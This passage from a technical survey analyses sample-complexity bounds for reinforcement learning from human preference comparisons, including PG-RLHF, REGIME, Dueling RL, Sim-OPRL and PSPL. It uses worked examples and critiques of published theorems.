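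A more recent version of the lemma ties this multiple to error in the features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies learners that can't observe the state directly. A robot that can't see into a cup, for example, must estimate the coffee level from its own movements, so the feature differences in its data are slightly wrong. The paper's bound has one term for the limited number of answers, one for the wrong features, and one for the added multiple of the identity. More answers reduce only the first term. If the state estimates are exact, the multiple can be arbitrarily small. The trajectories have a fixed number of steps T, so they need no cap. However, the slope constant still grows exponentially with T, and it multiplies both the sampling error and the error from wrong features.

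### The baseline policy

Lemma D.10 involves the features of a single trajectory, whereas comparisons give information only about differences. The proof bridges the gap by writing φ(τ₁) as [φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)] + φ(τ₂), where τ₂ comes from the baseline. The bracket is the kind of vector from which the comparison matrix is built. The leftover φ(τ₂) is not, and Du and colleagues introduce an assumption to control it. For every policy, every starting state and action of τ₁, and every direction v,

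E[(v·φ(τ₁) − v·φ(τ₂))²] ≥ c_base · E[(v·φ(τ₂))²],

for some constant c_base between 0 and 1. In words, wherever the baseline has sizeable features, the differences must be sizeable too.

Under this assumption, the leftover part contributes little in the long run. The comparison matrix multiplied by n grows in proportion to n along every direction that the baseline uses, so the baseline's average squared norm in the inverse of this scaled matrix is at most d/(c_base · n) in phase n. The sum over N phases is at most 2d·log(N)/c_base (Lemma D.12).

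Whether the assumption holds depends largely on how much the baseline's own trajectories vary. Let m be the mean and V the covariance matrix of φ(τ₂). The two trajectories are independent, so the variation of τ₂ alone contributes vᵀVv to the left-hand side, whatever τ₁ does. If V is invertible, it follows that the assumption holds with

c_base = 1/(1 + mᵀV⁻¹m).

For the coin-flipping robot with γ = 0.9, m is (5, 5) and V has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), which gives c_base = 0.47. Random lengths help here because they make the baseline's features vary in the direction of their mean. The assumption also holds trivially for a baseline that does nothing and has features of zero.

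The condition can fail completely when all trajectories have the same length. If each trajectory has ten steps, each fast or slow, the numbers of fast and slow steps always add up to ten, so the feature differences between trajectories are zero along (1, 1). The baseline's features are not zero in that direction, so no positive c_base satisfies the condition.

Random lengths don't always prevent this. Suppose each state-action pair has its own feature and the robot never returns to its initial state. Every trajectory that begins there contains exactly one step from that state. Let v have a 1 for each of that state's actions and 0 elsewhere. The feature difference between two such trajectories is always zero along v, while the baseline's component is always 1. Changing the weights along v adds the same constant to all these returns, so it doesn't affect the comparisons. The assumption covers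 every starting pair, including those in the initial state, so it fails for every possible baseline. The environment in which Du and colleagues test PG-RLHF has this structure.

After phase 0, however, the algorithm starts the first trajectory of each pair from the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.9, nine in ten of these starting points are outside the initial state, so the average squared difference along v is 0.9 instead of zero. Lemma D.14, a general version of the argument, requires the inequality only for the distributions that the learner samples. A weaker assumption about those distributions would therefore be enough for this part of the proof, and it can hold where the stated one fails.

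The pessimistic algorithms for fixed data avoid the question by subtracting a reference.

### The bound as a budget for human answers

The reward-error lemma is useless as a guide to how many comparisons to collect. With W = 164, the slope constant is about 3 × 10¹⁴². With 110 features, people would have to make about 6 × 10²⁸⁸ comparisons in each phase to bring the first term of εₙ down to 1.

The bound on the reward error increases with every additional comparison, because the cap has to hold for all trajectories and so rises with their number. With γ = 0.9, doubling the number of trajectories adds 6.6 steps to the cap, which multiplies κ by about 500,000. The lemma divides κ by √M, which grows by a factor of only 1.4.

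For the same reason, the parameter settings behind the main theorem have no solution as printed. They require M to be larger than a multiple of κ². But W is log(1/δ′)/(1 − γ) and δ′ is less than δ/M, so κ² is larger than M⁴ for every γ, and larger than M⁴⁰ for γ = 0.9. The theorem gives a number of samples that is polynomial in κ and other quantities, without accounting for the fact that κ depends on the number of samples. The problem is worse when the reward model is a neural network, because the exponent also grows with the square root of the network's width.

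One fix is to show people only trajectories of up to a fixed number of steps, so that κ no longer depends on M. This doesn't bias the fitted weights, because the Bradley-Terry model applies to whatever stretch of behaviour people watch. Requiring every fitted reward to lie between 0 and 1, as the true ones do, halves the exponent.

| Longest trajectory shown | Share of trajectories cut short | κ as in the lemma | κ with fitted rewards between 0 and 1 |
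|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | almost none | 3 × 10¹⁴² | 2 × 10⁷¹ |
| 44 | 1% | 2 × 10³⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 35% | 490 million | 22,000 |
| 5 | 59% | 22,000 | 150 |

Even the smaller constants reflect pairs of trajectories that hardly ever occur. Suppose the coin-flipping robot earns 1 for each fast step and 0 for each slow one. The slope of the sigmoid, averaged over the random trajectories with no cutting, is about 1/13. By the usual large-sample formula, it takes about 610 comparisons to estimate the weight of a fast step with a standard error of 0.1, and about 105 for a slow step. This helps explain how an algorithm with such a bound can work with a few thousand answers per phase.

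A fixed baseline can still cause difficulty as the learner improves. If the baseline always earns 0, the probability that people prefer the learner's trajectory is the sigmoid of its return, so each comparison amounts to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label. Liu and colleagues extend the exponential lower bound for such labels to rewards that are linear in known features. With ten steps per trajectory, an always-fast robot would beat this baseline almost every time, and one over the sigmoid's slope at the robot's return would be about 22,000.

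Random stopping reduces the problem. One trajectory in ten has a single step, and people's answers about short trajectories remain uncertain enough to be informative, so one over the average slope falls from 22,000 to 29. When trajectories can't be cut short, as with finished answers from a language model, the baseline itself has to improve. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes the exponential dependence in earlier online algorithms to the algorithms themselves, not to loose proofs. Earlier researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this dependence, but the paper presents one that does.

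## From reward error to policy error when the learner explores

In each phase, PG-RLHF fits a reward to that phase's comparisons and then trains a policy on the fitted reward plus an exploration bonus. An error in the reward weights changes the estimated value of every action, which changes the policy and the data that the next phase collects. Du and colleagues bound the loss of the final policy by tracking the error through these steps. As the number of comparisons grows, their bound falls much more slowly than the bounds for fixed data.

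### The inner loop

The optimiser is natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. Each phase runs T iterations with the same reward model. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Draw M_Q state-action pairs from the coverage distribution, the mixture of everything the policies so far have visited. Run the current policy from each pair and add up the fitted rewards and bonuses.
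2. Find weights θ for which φ(s, a)·θ plus the bonus at (s, a) best predicts these totals. The algorithm uses stochastic gradient descent, making one small correction for each sampled pair.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η φ(s, a)·θ), where η is the step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot's two actions start out equally likely and the fitted value of going fast is always 1 higher than that of going slow. With η = 0.3, the setting used in the experiments, the probability of going fast is 57% after one iteration and 95% after ten.

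Step 3 applies only in well-explored states, where no action has a bonus. In any other state, the policy picks at random among the actions that have a bonus. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the test for a bonus amounts to counting visits. Let v be the share of runs that stop at a pair, summed over the phases. Then φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ = 1/(1 + v), so the pair loses its bonus once v exceeds 1/β − 1. If the threshold β is 0.2 and 10% of the runs in each phase stop at the pair, this takes about 40 phases.

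The bonus equals the highest average total reward that any policy could earn, so reaching a poorly explored state looks at least as good as anything else. If all estimates are accurate, the new policy therefore either is nearly optimal or often visits poorly explored states. Those visits add to the coverage matrix until the bonuses for those states disappear.

### Five parts of the loss

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, by which a policy's loss equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the best policy's actions in the states the best policy visits. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions the original policy would choose in that state.

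PG-RLHF doesn't have access to these advantages, so it uses the fit from step 2. The proof connects the advantages to that fit through two intermediate steps, first the best linear fit to the action values under the true reward, then the best linear fit under the learned reward. The three gaps between neighbours in this chain are three of the five parts of the loss. The other two come from stopping the optimiser after T iterations and from time spent on poorly explored actions.

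| Part | Cause | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | Linear functions cannot match the true action values | √(A · ε_bias) |
| Reward estimation | M comparisons per phase | √(κβQNd) / (c_base · M)^{1/4} |
| Policy evaluation | M_Q sampled pairs per iteration | Q√(βN) / M_Q^{1/4} |
| Optimisation | T iterations per phase | Q/√T |
| Exploration | Visits to actions that still have a bonus | d/(βN) |

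Theorem 4.2 bounds the policy error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the last column, up to constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions, N the number of phases, κ the slope constant and c_base the constant from the assumption about the baseline policy. Q = 2/(1 − γ)², which is 200 for γ = 0.9, bounds the estimated values.

ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best linear fit under the true reward, measured in the states the best policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random. The learner makes this fit on the coverage distribution, so the error can be large if the best policy visits other states, and no amount of data removes it. The error is zero when each state-action pair has its own feature. It is also zero in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

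The summary of the theorem leaves out two terms in the full bound. One is proportional to √β, and the other, which comes from the multiple of the identity in the comparison matrix, is proportional to √β · N^{1/4}. Neither falls as people make more comparisons. For the statistical errors to go to zero with more samples, as Du and colleagues write, β must also fall as N grows, faster than 1/√N but more slowly than 1/N. They meet this condition by setting β proportional to ε⁵ and N proportional to 1/ε⁶ for a target error of ε.

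### The elliptical potential lemma

To bound the reward-estimation part, the proof first bounds the error in an action's value, using the inequality from the previous section. Up to a factor of 2, this error is at most

E‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ_HF⁻¹} · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ_HF},

where the trajectory τ starts with that action. The maximum likelihood bound controls the second factor. The first is large when the new policy behaves in a way that people have not yet compared, and every phase produces a new policy.

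The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. Start with the matrix G₀ = ζI, and in round n add the outer product xₙxₙᵀ. If no xₙ has a squared length above ζ, and ζ is at least 1, then the sum over N rounds of xₙᵀGₙ₋₁⁻¹xₙ is at most

2 · log(det G_N / det G₀).

Each term u measures how poorly the earlier vectors cover the new one. Adding the new vector multiplies the determinant by 1 + u, so the determinant's logarithm rises by log(1 + u), which is at least u/2 because u is at most 1. The logarithm can grow by only about d·log N in total, so coverage must be good in most rounds.

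Suppose every trajectory contains one fast step, with features (1, 0), and one slow step, with features (0, 1). People compare each trajectory with a baseline in which the robot does nothing, so every feature difference is (1, 1). With ζ = 4, the squared norms in Gₙ₋₁⁻¹ are as follows.

| Round | Whole trajectory, (1, 1) | One fast step, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.148 |
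| 100 | 0.010 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Sum over 1,000 rounds | 6.5 | 127 |

For the whole trajectory, the lemma limits the sum to 12.4. It gives no limit for the single step, because the matrix is never updated with that step's vector. The single step's norm therefore never approaches zero, and a proof that added up such norms would fail.

If the robot switches to two fast steps after 1,000 rounds, the new trajectory has features (2, 0) and a squared norm of 0.50. The squared norm falls to 0.33 after people have compared the trajectory for one round, and to 0.01 after 100 rounds.

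For PG-RLHF, the proof applies the lemma to the differences from the baseline and uses the baseline assumption for the leftover part of each trajectory sum. The squared norms of the sums, in the inverse of n times the comparison matrix, then add up to at most

4d · log(1 + N/d) + (4d/c_base) · log N.

This limit is informative only when there are many phases. The multiple of the identity in the matrix already keeps each squared norm to at most 1/4, so the sum over N phases is at most N/4, which is 7.5 for the 30 phases in the experiments. With 30 phases and the experiments' 110 features, the formula gives at least 1,600. Even with c_base = 1, it falls below N/4 only after about 28,000 phases.

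In the exploration part, the same lemma applies to single steps because the coverage matrix is a sum over them. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a policy stops at a pair with φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ ≥ β is at most 1/β times the average of that quantity. Summing these bounds over phases gives a total of order d/β, and dividing by N gives the last entry in the table of the five parts.

### Where the power −1/4 comes from

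With fixed data, the policy error falls as M^{−1/2}. The reward-estimation term in Theorem 4.2 falls only as M^{−1/4}, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four.

The parameter error and the error in the action values both fall as M^{−1/2}. The rate slows to M^{−1/4} late in the proof, in Lemma D.11, which compares the best linear fit under the true reward with the best fit under the learned one. If the action values under the two rewards differ by e on average, each candidate fit's mean squared loss differs by at most 4Qe between the two problems. The mean squared difference between the two best fits is then at most 8Qe, so the root mean squared difference is at most √(8Qe). Since e falls as M^{−1/2}, this bound falls only as M^{−1/4}.

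This step uses the steepest slope of the squared loss, but the loss is flat near its minimum. A standard fact about least squares gives a tighter bound. Both fits are projections onto the same convex set of linear functions, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. The root-mean-square difference between the fits is therefore at most the root-mean-square difference between the action values. If γ = 0.9 and the learned reward changes every action value by 0.01, Lemma D.11 bounds the difference between the fits by 4, while the projection argument bounds it by 0.01. For fixed N and β, using the projection argument in the rest of the proof restores the rate M^{−1/2}. So the slow rate comes from the proof, and collecting data while learning doesn't by itself make comparisons less informative.

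The policy-evaluation part of the bound also scales as M_Q^{−1/4}, for a similar reason. The proof shows that stochastic gradient descent brings the squared loss to within order M_Q^{−1/2} of its minimum, and then takes a square root.

### The neural-network version

NN-PG-RLHF replaces the linear functions with two-layer neural networks with m hidden units. Training changes only the first layer and keeps its weights within distance R of their random starting values. For large m, the network is nearly linear in its weights over this region, so the proof can treat the gradient at the starting weights as a feature vector with md entries and reuse most of the linear argument.

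Du and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in a class that networks approach as m goes to infinity. A finite network can't match that reward exactly, so people's answers come from a slightly different model than the one being fitted. They compare the fitted network with the best approximation to the true reward in the linearised class, and bound the extra error that the mismatch causes.

Theorem 5.2 has the same five parts and two new ones. The first comes from training the reward network by stochastic gradient descent and shrinks as the number of training steps to the power −1/8, because the proof takes one more square root. The second is the neural approximation error, which the theorem gives as order m^{−1/16}. At that rate, the network would have to be 65,536 times as wide to halve the error.

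The full bound multiplies m^{−1/16} by the square root of a slope constant that grows exponentially with √m, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for wide networks. If the starting weights of each unit can have length 1 and trajectories have at most 10 steps, going from 100 to 400 units reduces m^{−1/16} by 8% but multiplies that square root by about 10⁴³. The same term also contains M^{1/8}, so it increases with the number of comparisons.

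### Human answers as a share of all samples

Du and colleagues say their analysis explains why a small amount of human feedback can be enough. The reward model stays fixed during T rounds of policy evaluation and improvement, so people answer M questions per phase while the optimiser uses T · M_Q samples. If M = M_Q, there are 1/T as many questions as samples, which is 2% for T = 50, 1% for T = 100 and 0.5% for T = 200.

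Conference slides by Du and colleagues give measured ratios of 0.962%, 0.490% and 0.248%, about half as large because of a difference in counting. Each evaluation sample takes two trajectories, one to reach a starting pair and one to estimate its value, and the measured ratios match 1/(2T + 4). A comparison also takes two trajectories, so people see 1/(T + 2) of all trajectories, which is close to 1/T.

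These ratios follow from the chosen settings and would be the same if the algorithm had learned nothing. Running the optimiser for longer lowers the ratio but doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed. With 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons each, people would make 75,000 comparisons whatever the value of T. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported for short clips, that would take 60 to 100 hours.

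The theorem also doesn't support setting M equal to M_Q. Du and colleagues justify it by the shared power of −1/4, but the factors in front differ. In their own settings for a target error ε, M is larger than M_Q by a factor of

κ²d² / (Q² · c_base),

apart from constants and logarithms. For trajectories of at most ten steps, with fitted rewards between 0 and 1, κ is 22,000. With γ = 0.9 and 110 features, the factor is then about 150 million, even if c_base is close to 1.

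The number of comparisons can rise steeply even as the ratio of comparisons to samples falls. If we treat κ as fixed, the theorem's settings require total comparisons proportional to 1/ε¹² and total samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁸. Halving ε therefore multiplies the comparisons by 4,096 and the samples by 262,144, so the ratio falls by a factor of 64. This drop in the ratio depends on the printed sample requirement for the comparison matrix, which is too small. Under the corrected requirement from the previous section, the number of comparisons per phase has to grow as N², like the number of samples for the coverage matrix, and the ratio stays roughly constant as ε shrinks.

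### The Bidirectional Lock experiment

Du and colleagues tested the linear algorithm in an environment with 22 states and 5 actions. The states are a starting state, an end state and two "locks" with five good and five bad states each. In the starting state, the good action leads to the first good state of lock 1. The other four actions lead at random to a bad state of lock 1, the first good state of lock 2 or a bad state of lock 2. Inside a lock, the good action moves to the next good state with probability 0.95. Any other action leads to the bad states, and the learner cannot return from them to the good ones.

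The last good state gives a reward of 1 in lock 1 and 0.3 in lock 2. Each bad state gives 0.02, and all other states give nothing. Exploration is difficult because a learner that seeks immediate reward will prefer the bad states. With γ = 0.9, a policy that acts at random reaches the end of lock 1 only about once in 6,500 trajectories.

The algorithm ran for 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons each, or 75,000 in total. (The slides give 50 phases, which would make 125,000.) Each state-action pair had its own feature, for 110 weights in total. The team ran PG-RLHF and PC-PG, the version with known rewards, 50 times for each of T = 50, 100 and 200, and plotted the loss as a fraction of the best policy's value with 95% confidence intervals. PG-RLHF learned the optimal policy and performed about as well as PC-PG, but used slightly more samples.

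This shows that the method can explore and learn a reward at the same time in a small environment. It doesn't show how many comparisons the method needs, because every run used 2,500 per phase. Far fewer may be enough. A trajectory that completes lock 1 earns 0.7 more than one that completes lock 2. By the usual large-sample formula, about 37 direct comparisons would estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.35. Testing 25 or 250 comparisons per phase would have shown more about the human effort required than varying T did.

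The results do not test the theorem either, because its bound is far too large at these settings. The best policy's value is about 0.49, so no policy can fall short of it by more than that, but the optimisation part of the bound alone is about 360 for T = 200. The proof also requires a step size of at most 1/400, while the experiments used 0.3.

### Later algorithms

The preference version of the algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* has a much better rate, with the number of comparisons growing as 1/ε², as it does with fixed data. Rewards need not be linear, and the bound depends on coverability instead of the number of features. The proof also doesn't require an assumption like the one PG-RLHF makes about its baseline. But the algorithm searches jointly over reward models and value functions, which is hard to do in practice.

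Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that search by exploring at random. Their algorithm relies on an ordinary reinforcement learning solver, which they assume works well enough. They bound both the total loss during learning and the loss of the last policy. Theorem 4.2, by contrast, applies to a policy chosen at random from all phases, including early ones that may be poor. In their experiments, the method was competitive with learning from known rewards and used few comparisons.

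Other researchers have put the bonus into the reward fit. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* describes several algorithms from 2024 that choose the reward model r to maximise

log-likelihood of the answers + α · (highest value any policy can reach under r).

The second term raises the estimated reward of behaviour about which the answers give little information, so the policy tries it. Unlike the bonus in PG-RLHF, this newer kind of bonus depends on the answers. But *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses of this kind can fail to favour rarely sampled responses when training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model.

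All these guarantees depend on the assumed model of how people answer. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) studies how to identify the best policy when the comparisons come from a less reliable source, a "subpar expert", and the transitions are also unknown.

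## Choosing which trajectories to compare

Unlike PG-RLHF, several algorithms choose trajectory pairs by how much information a new comparison would add to the earlier ones. Some choose all the pairs before anyone compares them, while others choose again after every comparison.

### REGIME: explore first, ask later

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) separate exploration from human feedback in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their five-stage algorithm, REGIME, assumes the reward is linear in d known features. Each of the H steps in a trajectory has its own weights, so the trajectory's feature vector has Hd entries.

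1. Explore without rewards and fit a model of the transitions. The model must be accurate on average under every policy, not only under good ones.
2. Start with the matrix Σ = λI. Find the two policies whose mean feature vectors, according to the model, differ most in the norm of Σ⁻¹. Add the outer product of this difference to Σ, and repeat until there are N pairs of policies.
3. Run both policies of each pair once, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
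4. Ask people to compare each pair, and fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
5. Return the policy with the highest value under the fitted reward and the transition model.

People take part only in step 4, where they can answer all N questions in parallel.

Suppose the robot has three policies. One always goes slow, one takes a single fast step, and one spills once. Their mean features are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we assume the weights are the same at every step. With λ = 2, REGIME first pairs the second policy with the third twice, because they differ in both features. All three pairs are then equally uncertain, and REGIME picks each about a third of the time from there on. Measured with the inverse of the average outer product, the difference between any two policies ends up with a norm of √2. In the earlier dataset, with 9,900 comparisons about speed and 100 about spills, the norm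 for one spill was 10. The balanced selection therefore needs about one-fiftieth as many comparisons to estimate the spill weight equally well.

REGIME selects comparisons without accounting for how predictable the answers will be. If two trajectories differ by x in a single feature whose true weight is 1, REGIME assigns the comparison a value of x², but the information an answer gives about the weight is x² times the slope of the sigmoid at x.

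| Feature difference | Value to REGIME (x²) | Information from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0045 |

REGIME selects a trajectory pair with a difference of 10 over one with a difference of 2.4, although a human's answer about the first pair gives only about 1% as much information. It can't correct for this because it selects all the pairs before collecting any evidence about the reward.

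### Why the same pairs serve many rewards

The proof starts from the inequality in the opening section, by which the policy error is at most

(φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)) · (θ⋆ − θ̂),

where φ(π) is the mean feature vector of π. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits this into a coverage factor and an estimation error. Nobody knows π⋆ or π̂ when REGIME selects the pairs. But these two policies were candidates in every round, and the algorithm always picked a pair with at least as large a norm. By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared norms of the selected pairs add up to at most 2Hd · log(1 + N/(Hd)). After N rounds, the squared norm for any two policies is therefore at most

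2Hd · log(1 + N/(Hd)) / N.

REGIME thus creates all-policy coverage itself, which is why it doesn't need pessimism.

Zhan and colleagues bound the estimation error with the maximum likelihood bound of Zhu and colleagues. That bound uses the differences between the trajectories people actually compare, while Σ uses mean differences between policies. On average, the actual differences are at least as informative in every direction, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. REGIME does not account for this extra variation. Two runs of the coin-flipping robot have the same mean features, so REGIME assigns no value to comparing them, although such comparisons can show whether fast steps are better than slow ones.

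Steps 1 to 3 do not use a reward, and the coverage bound holds for every pair of policies. The same trajectories therefore work for any reward that is linear in the features. Developers could ask one group which trajectory is safer and another which is more comfortable for passengers, then fit two rewards and train two policies. They would still need N answers for each reward. If safety depends on something missing from the features, the guarantee does not apply.

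### How many answers and trajectories

Theorem 1 requires a number of answers of order

λκ²B²R²H⁴d² · log(1/δ)/ε²,

where R limits the length of each step's feature vector and B the length of its weights. Since λ must be at least 4HR², the dependence on the horizon is really H⁵. The proof supports a better result, because it bounds the estimation error by a sum of terms and then replaces the sum with a product. Keeping the terms separate gives order

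(κ² + H²B²R²) · H²d²/ε²,

apart from logarithms.

The paper's printed formula for the slope constant also doesn't match its definition. For returns up to r_max, the definition gives 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max), but the printed formula has 2r_max in the exponents. With r_max = 2, the definition gives 9.5 and the printed formula gives 57, and the required numbers of answers differ by a factor of 35.

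Neither version depends on the number of states or how hard the transitions are to learn. That difficulty affects only the number of trajectories, which need no human answers. If the transition probabilities are also linear in the features, a variant of REGIME needs on the order of (d⁵ + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs regardless of the number of states, leaving out factors of H, B and R. In another variant, people compare single actions, and the slope constant for differences between actions replaces κ.

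The selection in step 2 is hard to compute because it searches over all pairs of policies. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent, which may not find the best pair.

### Choosing after every answer

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) had earlier studied a learner that receives a comparison in every round. Their goal is low regret, where regret is the average shortfall of the two policies in each round, summed over T rounds. Low regret matters when poor behaviour during learning is harmful, as with a robot that works among people.

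In each round, Dueling RL fits the reward and discards every policy that another policy clearly beats, given the remaining uncertainty. From the rest, it runs the two policies whose mean features differ most in the norm of the inverse comparison matrix, and a person compares the resulting trajectories. REGIME uses the same norm but searches over all policies. Because Dueling RL discards poor policies, it tends to compare policies with similar returns as learning goes on, which makes the answers more informative.

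When the transitions are known, Theorem 1 bounds the regret by order κd√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the limits on features and weights. The average loss per round is then at most ε after about κ²d²/ε² rounds. The constants are so large that, with two features, weights and trajectory features of length at most 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average loss exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first three million rounds.

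Unknown transitions add two terms to the regret,

H² · √(SAdT) + H^{3/2} · S · √(AdT),

for S states and A actions. Because every round includes a question, people also answer questions in rounds that serve mainly to learn the transitions. Zhan and colleagues compare the two methods, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors of H, B and R. The following figures apply their formulas to 1,000 states, 5 actions and κ = 9.5, and all of them are to be multiplied by 1/ε².

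| Reward features | Trajectory pairs, both methods | Human answers, Dueling RL | Human answers, REGIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 million | 50 million | 9,100 |
| 5,000 (one per state-action pair) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 2.3 billion |

REGIME saves the most human comparisons when the environment is complicated but the reward is simple. If every state-action pair has its own weight, people still have to make a great many comparisons, and REGIME reduces the number only by a factor of 12.

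### Turning comparisons into rewards

A third approach leaves exploration to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the rewards it needs. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between the algorithm and the people. The interface stores a set of reward functions that are consistent with the people's answers so far, and a fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface responds in one of two ways.

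- If all remaining reward functions nearly agree on the return difference between τ and τ₀, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
- Otherwise people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface converts the share who prefer τ into a return difference by inverting the sigmoid, and drops reward functions that fit the collected differences badly.

Theorem 4 states that the learner needs no more trajectories than the standard algorithm would with true rewards. The number of human answers is of order

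κ² · d_R² / g²,

apart from logarithms. Here g is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm tolerates, and d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class. This is roughly the largest number of trajectories, taken one after another, whose returns can each still be surprising given the earlier ones. For linear rewards with d features it is of order d.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the number of answers doesn't grow with the number of trajectories, but it can still be larger. For a small environment in which people compare single state-action pairs, their bounds are H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² answers. With the 110 state-action pairs of the Bidirectional Lock, H = 10 and κ = 5.1, the bound on answers is nearly 300 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much of this difference comes from the general argument, which limits the total squared error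 over all queried items. Comparing each state-action pair with a fixed one until its error is about ε/H would take order κ²H²SA/ε² answers, fewer by a factor of SA.

A practical weakness is the need to repeat the same comparison many times. For d_R = 10, a tolerance of 0.1 at the interface, κ = 5.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for m gives about 137,000 comparisons of the same two items, not counting its unspecified constant. The analysis treats these answers as independent, but one person asked twice will usually repeat the first answer, and different people may have different preferences. The paper raises a similar doubt about its result for rankings, which assumes that a person shown several copies of two items would rank each copy independently.

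### Asking about a fixed pool

Sometimes the learner can't run new trajectories, as when it learns from hospital records, but experts can still answer questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose the questions.

- Uniform sampling draws random pairs from the recordings.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the recorded pair for which plausible reward models disagree most about the probability of each answer.
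- Sim-OPRL, their own method, fits a transition model to the recordings. For each plausible reward model, it finds the best policy in a pessimistic version of the transition model. It then picks the two of these policies whose trajectories the reward models disagree about most, and shows people a simulated trajectory from each.

The third method ignores uncertainty about behaviour that no plausible reward would make optimal. All three methods choose the final policy using pessimistic estimates of both the rewards and the transitions.

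Their bound on the policy error has a transition term ε_T, which depends only on the recordings, and a reward term. With N_p answers, the reward term for recorded pairs is

2ακ · C_R · √( c · log(𝒩/δ)/N_p ),

where C_R measures how well the recorded comparisons cover the best policy and 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the reward class. For uniform sampling α = 1, and for uncertainty sampling α is at most 1, but the theorem doesn't say how much smaller. For Sim-OPRL, the bound has neither α nor C_R.

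A bound that leaves out coverage entirely is too optimistic. If the options are all vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and the reward is linear, the worst-case policy error after N_p comparisons is of order d/√N_p, whichever pairs people compare. The stated bound would give order √(d · log(N_p)/N_p), which is smaller when d is large. Choosing pairs well can improve coverage, but in the example with three robot policies, even the best choice left a norm of √2, the square root of the number of features.

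The table shows how many answers each method needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows an online method that can run new trajectories in the real environment.

| Environment | Uniform | Uncertainty | Sim-OPRL | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
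| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer than half as many answers as uniform sampling in every row. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, it needed 225 answers, while uncertainty sampling needed 642 and the online method needed 75.

These savings depend on the transition model. According to Pace and colleagues, the number of answers needed to reach a target error ε grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε_T is the transition model's error. If the target is 20 points and the transition error is 10, a perfect transition model would cut the number of answers to a quarter. If the transition error is above 20, no number of answers is enough to guarantee the target. In the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL did worse when it was not pessimistic about transitions, because it asked about simulated behaviour that the recordings barely covered.

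### Adding to old answers

Developers often already have a set of comparisons and can collect only a limited number of new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* proposes PSPL, which uses the old comparisons to form a probability distribution over rewards and transitions. In each round, PSPL draws two random samples from this distribution, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks a rater to compare the resulting trajectories. While the best policy is still unclear, the two policies often differ, so the comparison helps to decide between them. PSPL gives old comparisons more weight if the rater was more competent, which depends on how well the rater knows the true reward and how consistently the rater picks the trajectory that seems better.

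Theorem 4.4 bounds the final policy's loss after K new comparisons by order √(δ₂S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ₂ shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons, N. For the lock's 22 states and 5 actions, with H = 10, N = 200, K = 100, a 10% chance of a wrong answer and 95% overall confidence (δ₁ = 0.05/3), the bound is below 0.00001. This can't hold for every dataset, because old recordings that never enter lock 1 contain no information about the reward at its end, and the formula has no term for coverage. The formula for the chance of a wrong answer is also suspect, since it rises as the rater's knowledge improves, which a sign error in the exponent would explain.

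In tests on two standard control problems, PSPL's loss was lower when it had more old comparisons and when the raters were more competent. PSPL also did better than Dueling RL, but Dueling RL started without the old comparisons, so the test doesn't separate the effect of choosing better questions from that of having more data.

### Repairing a flawed reward

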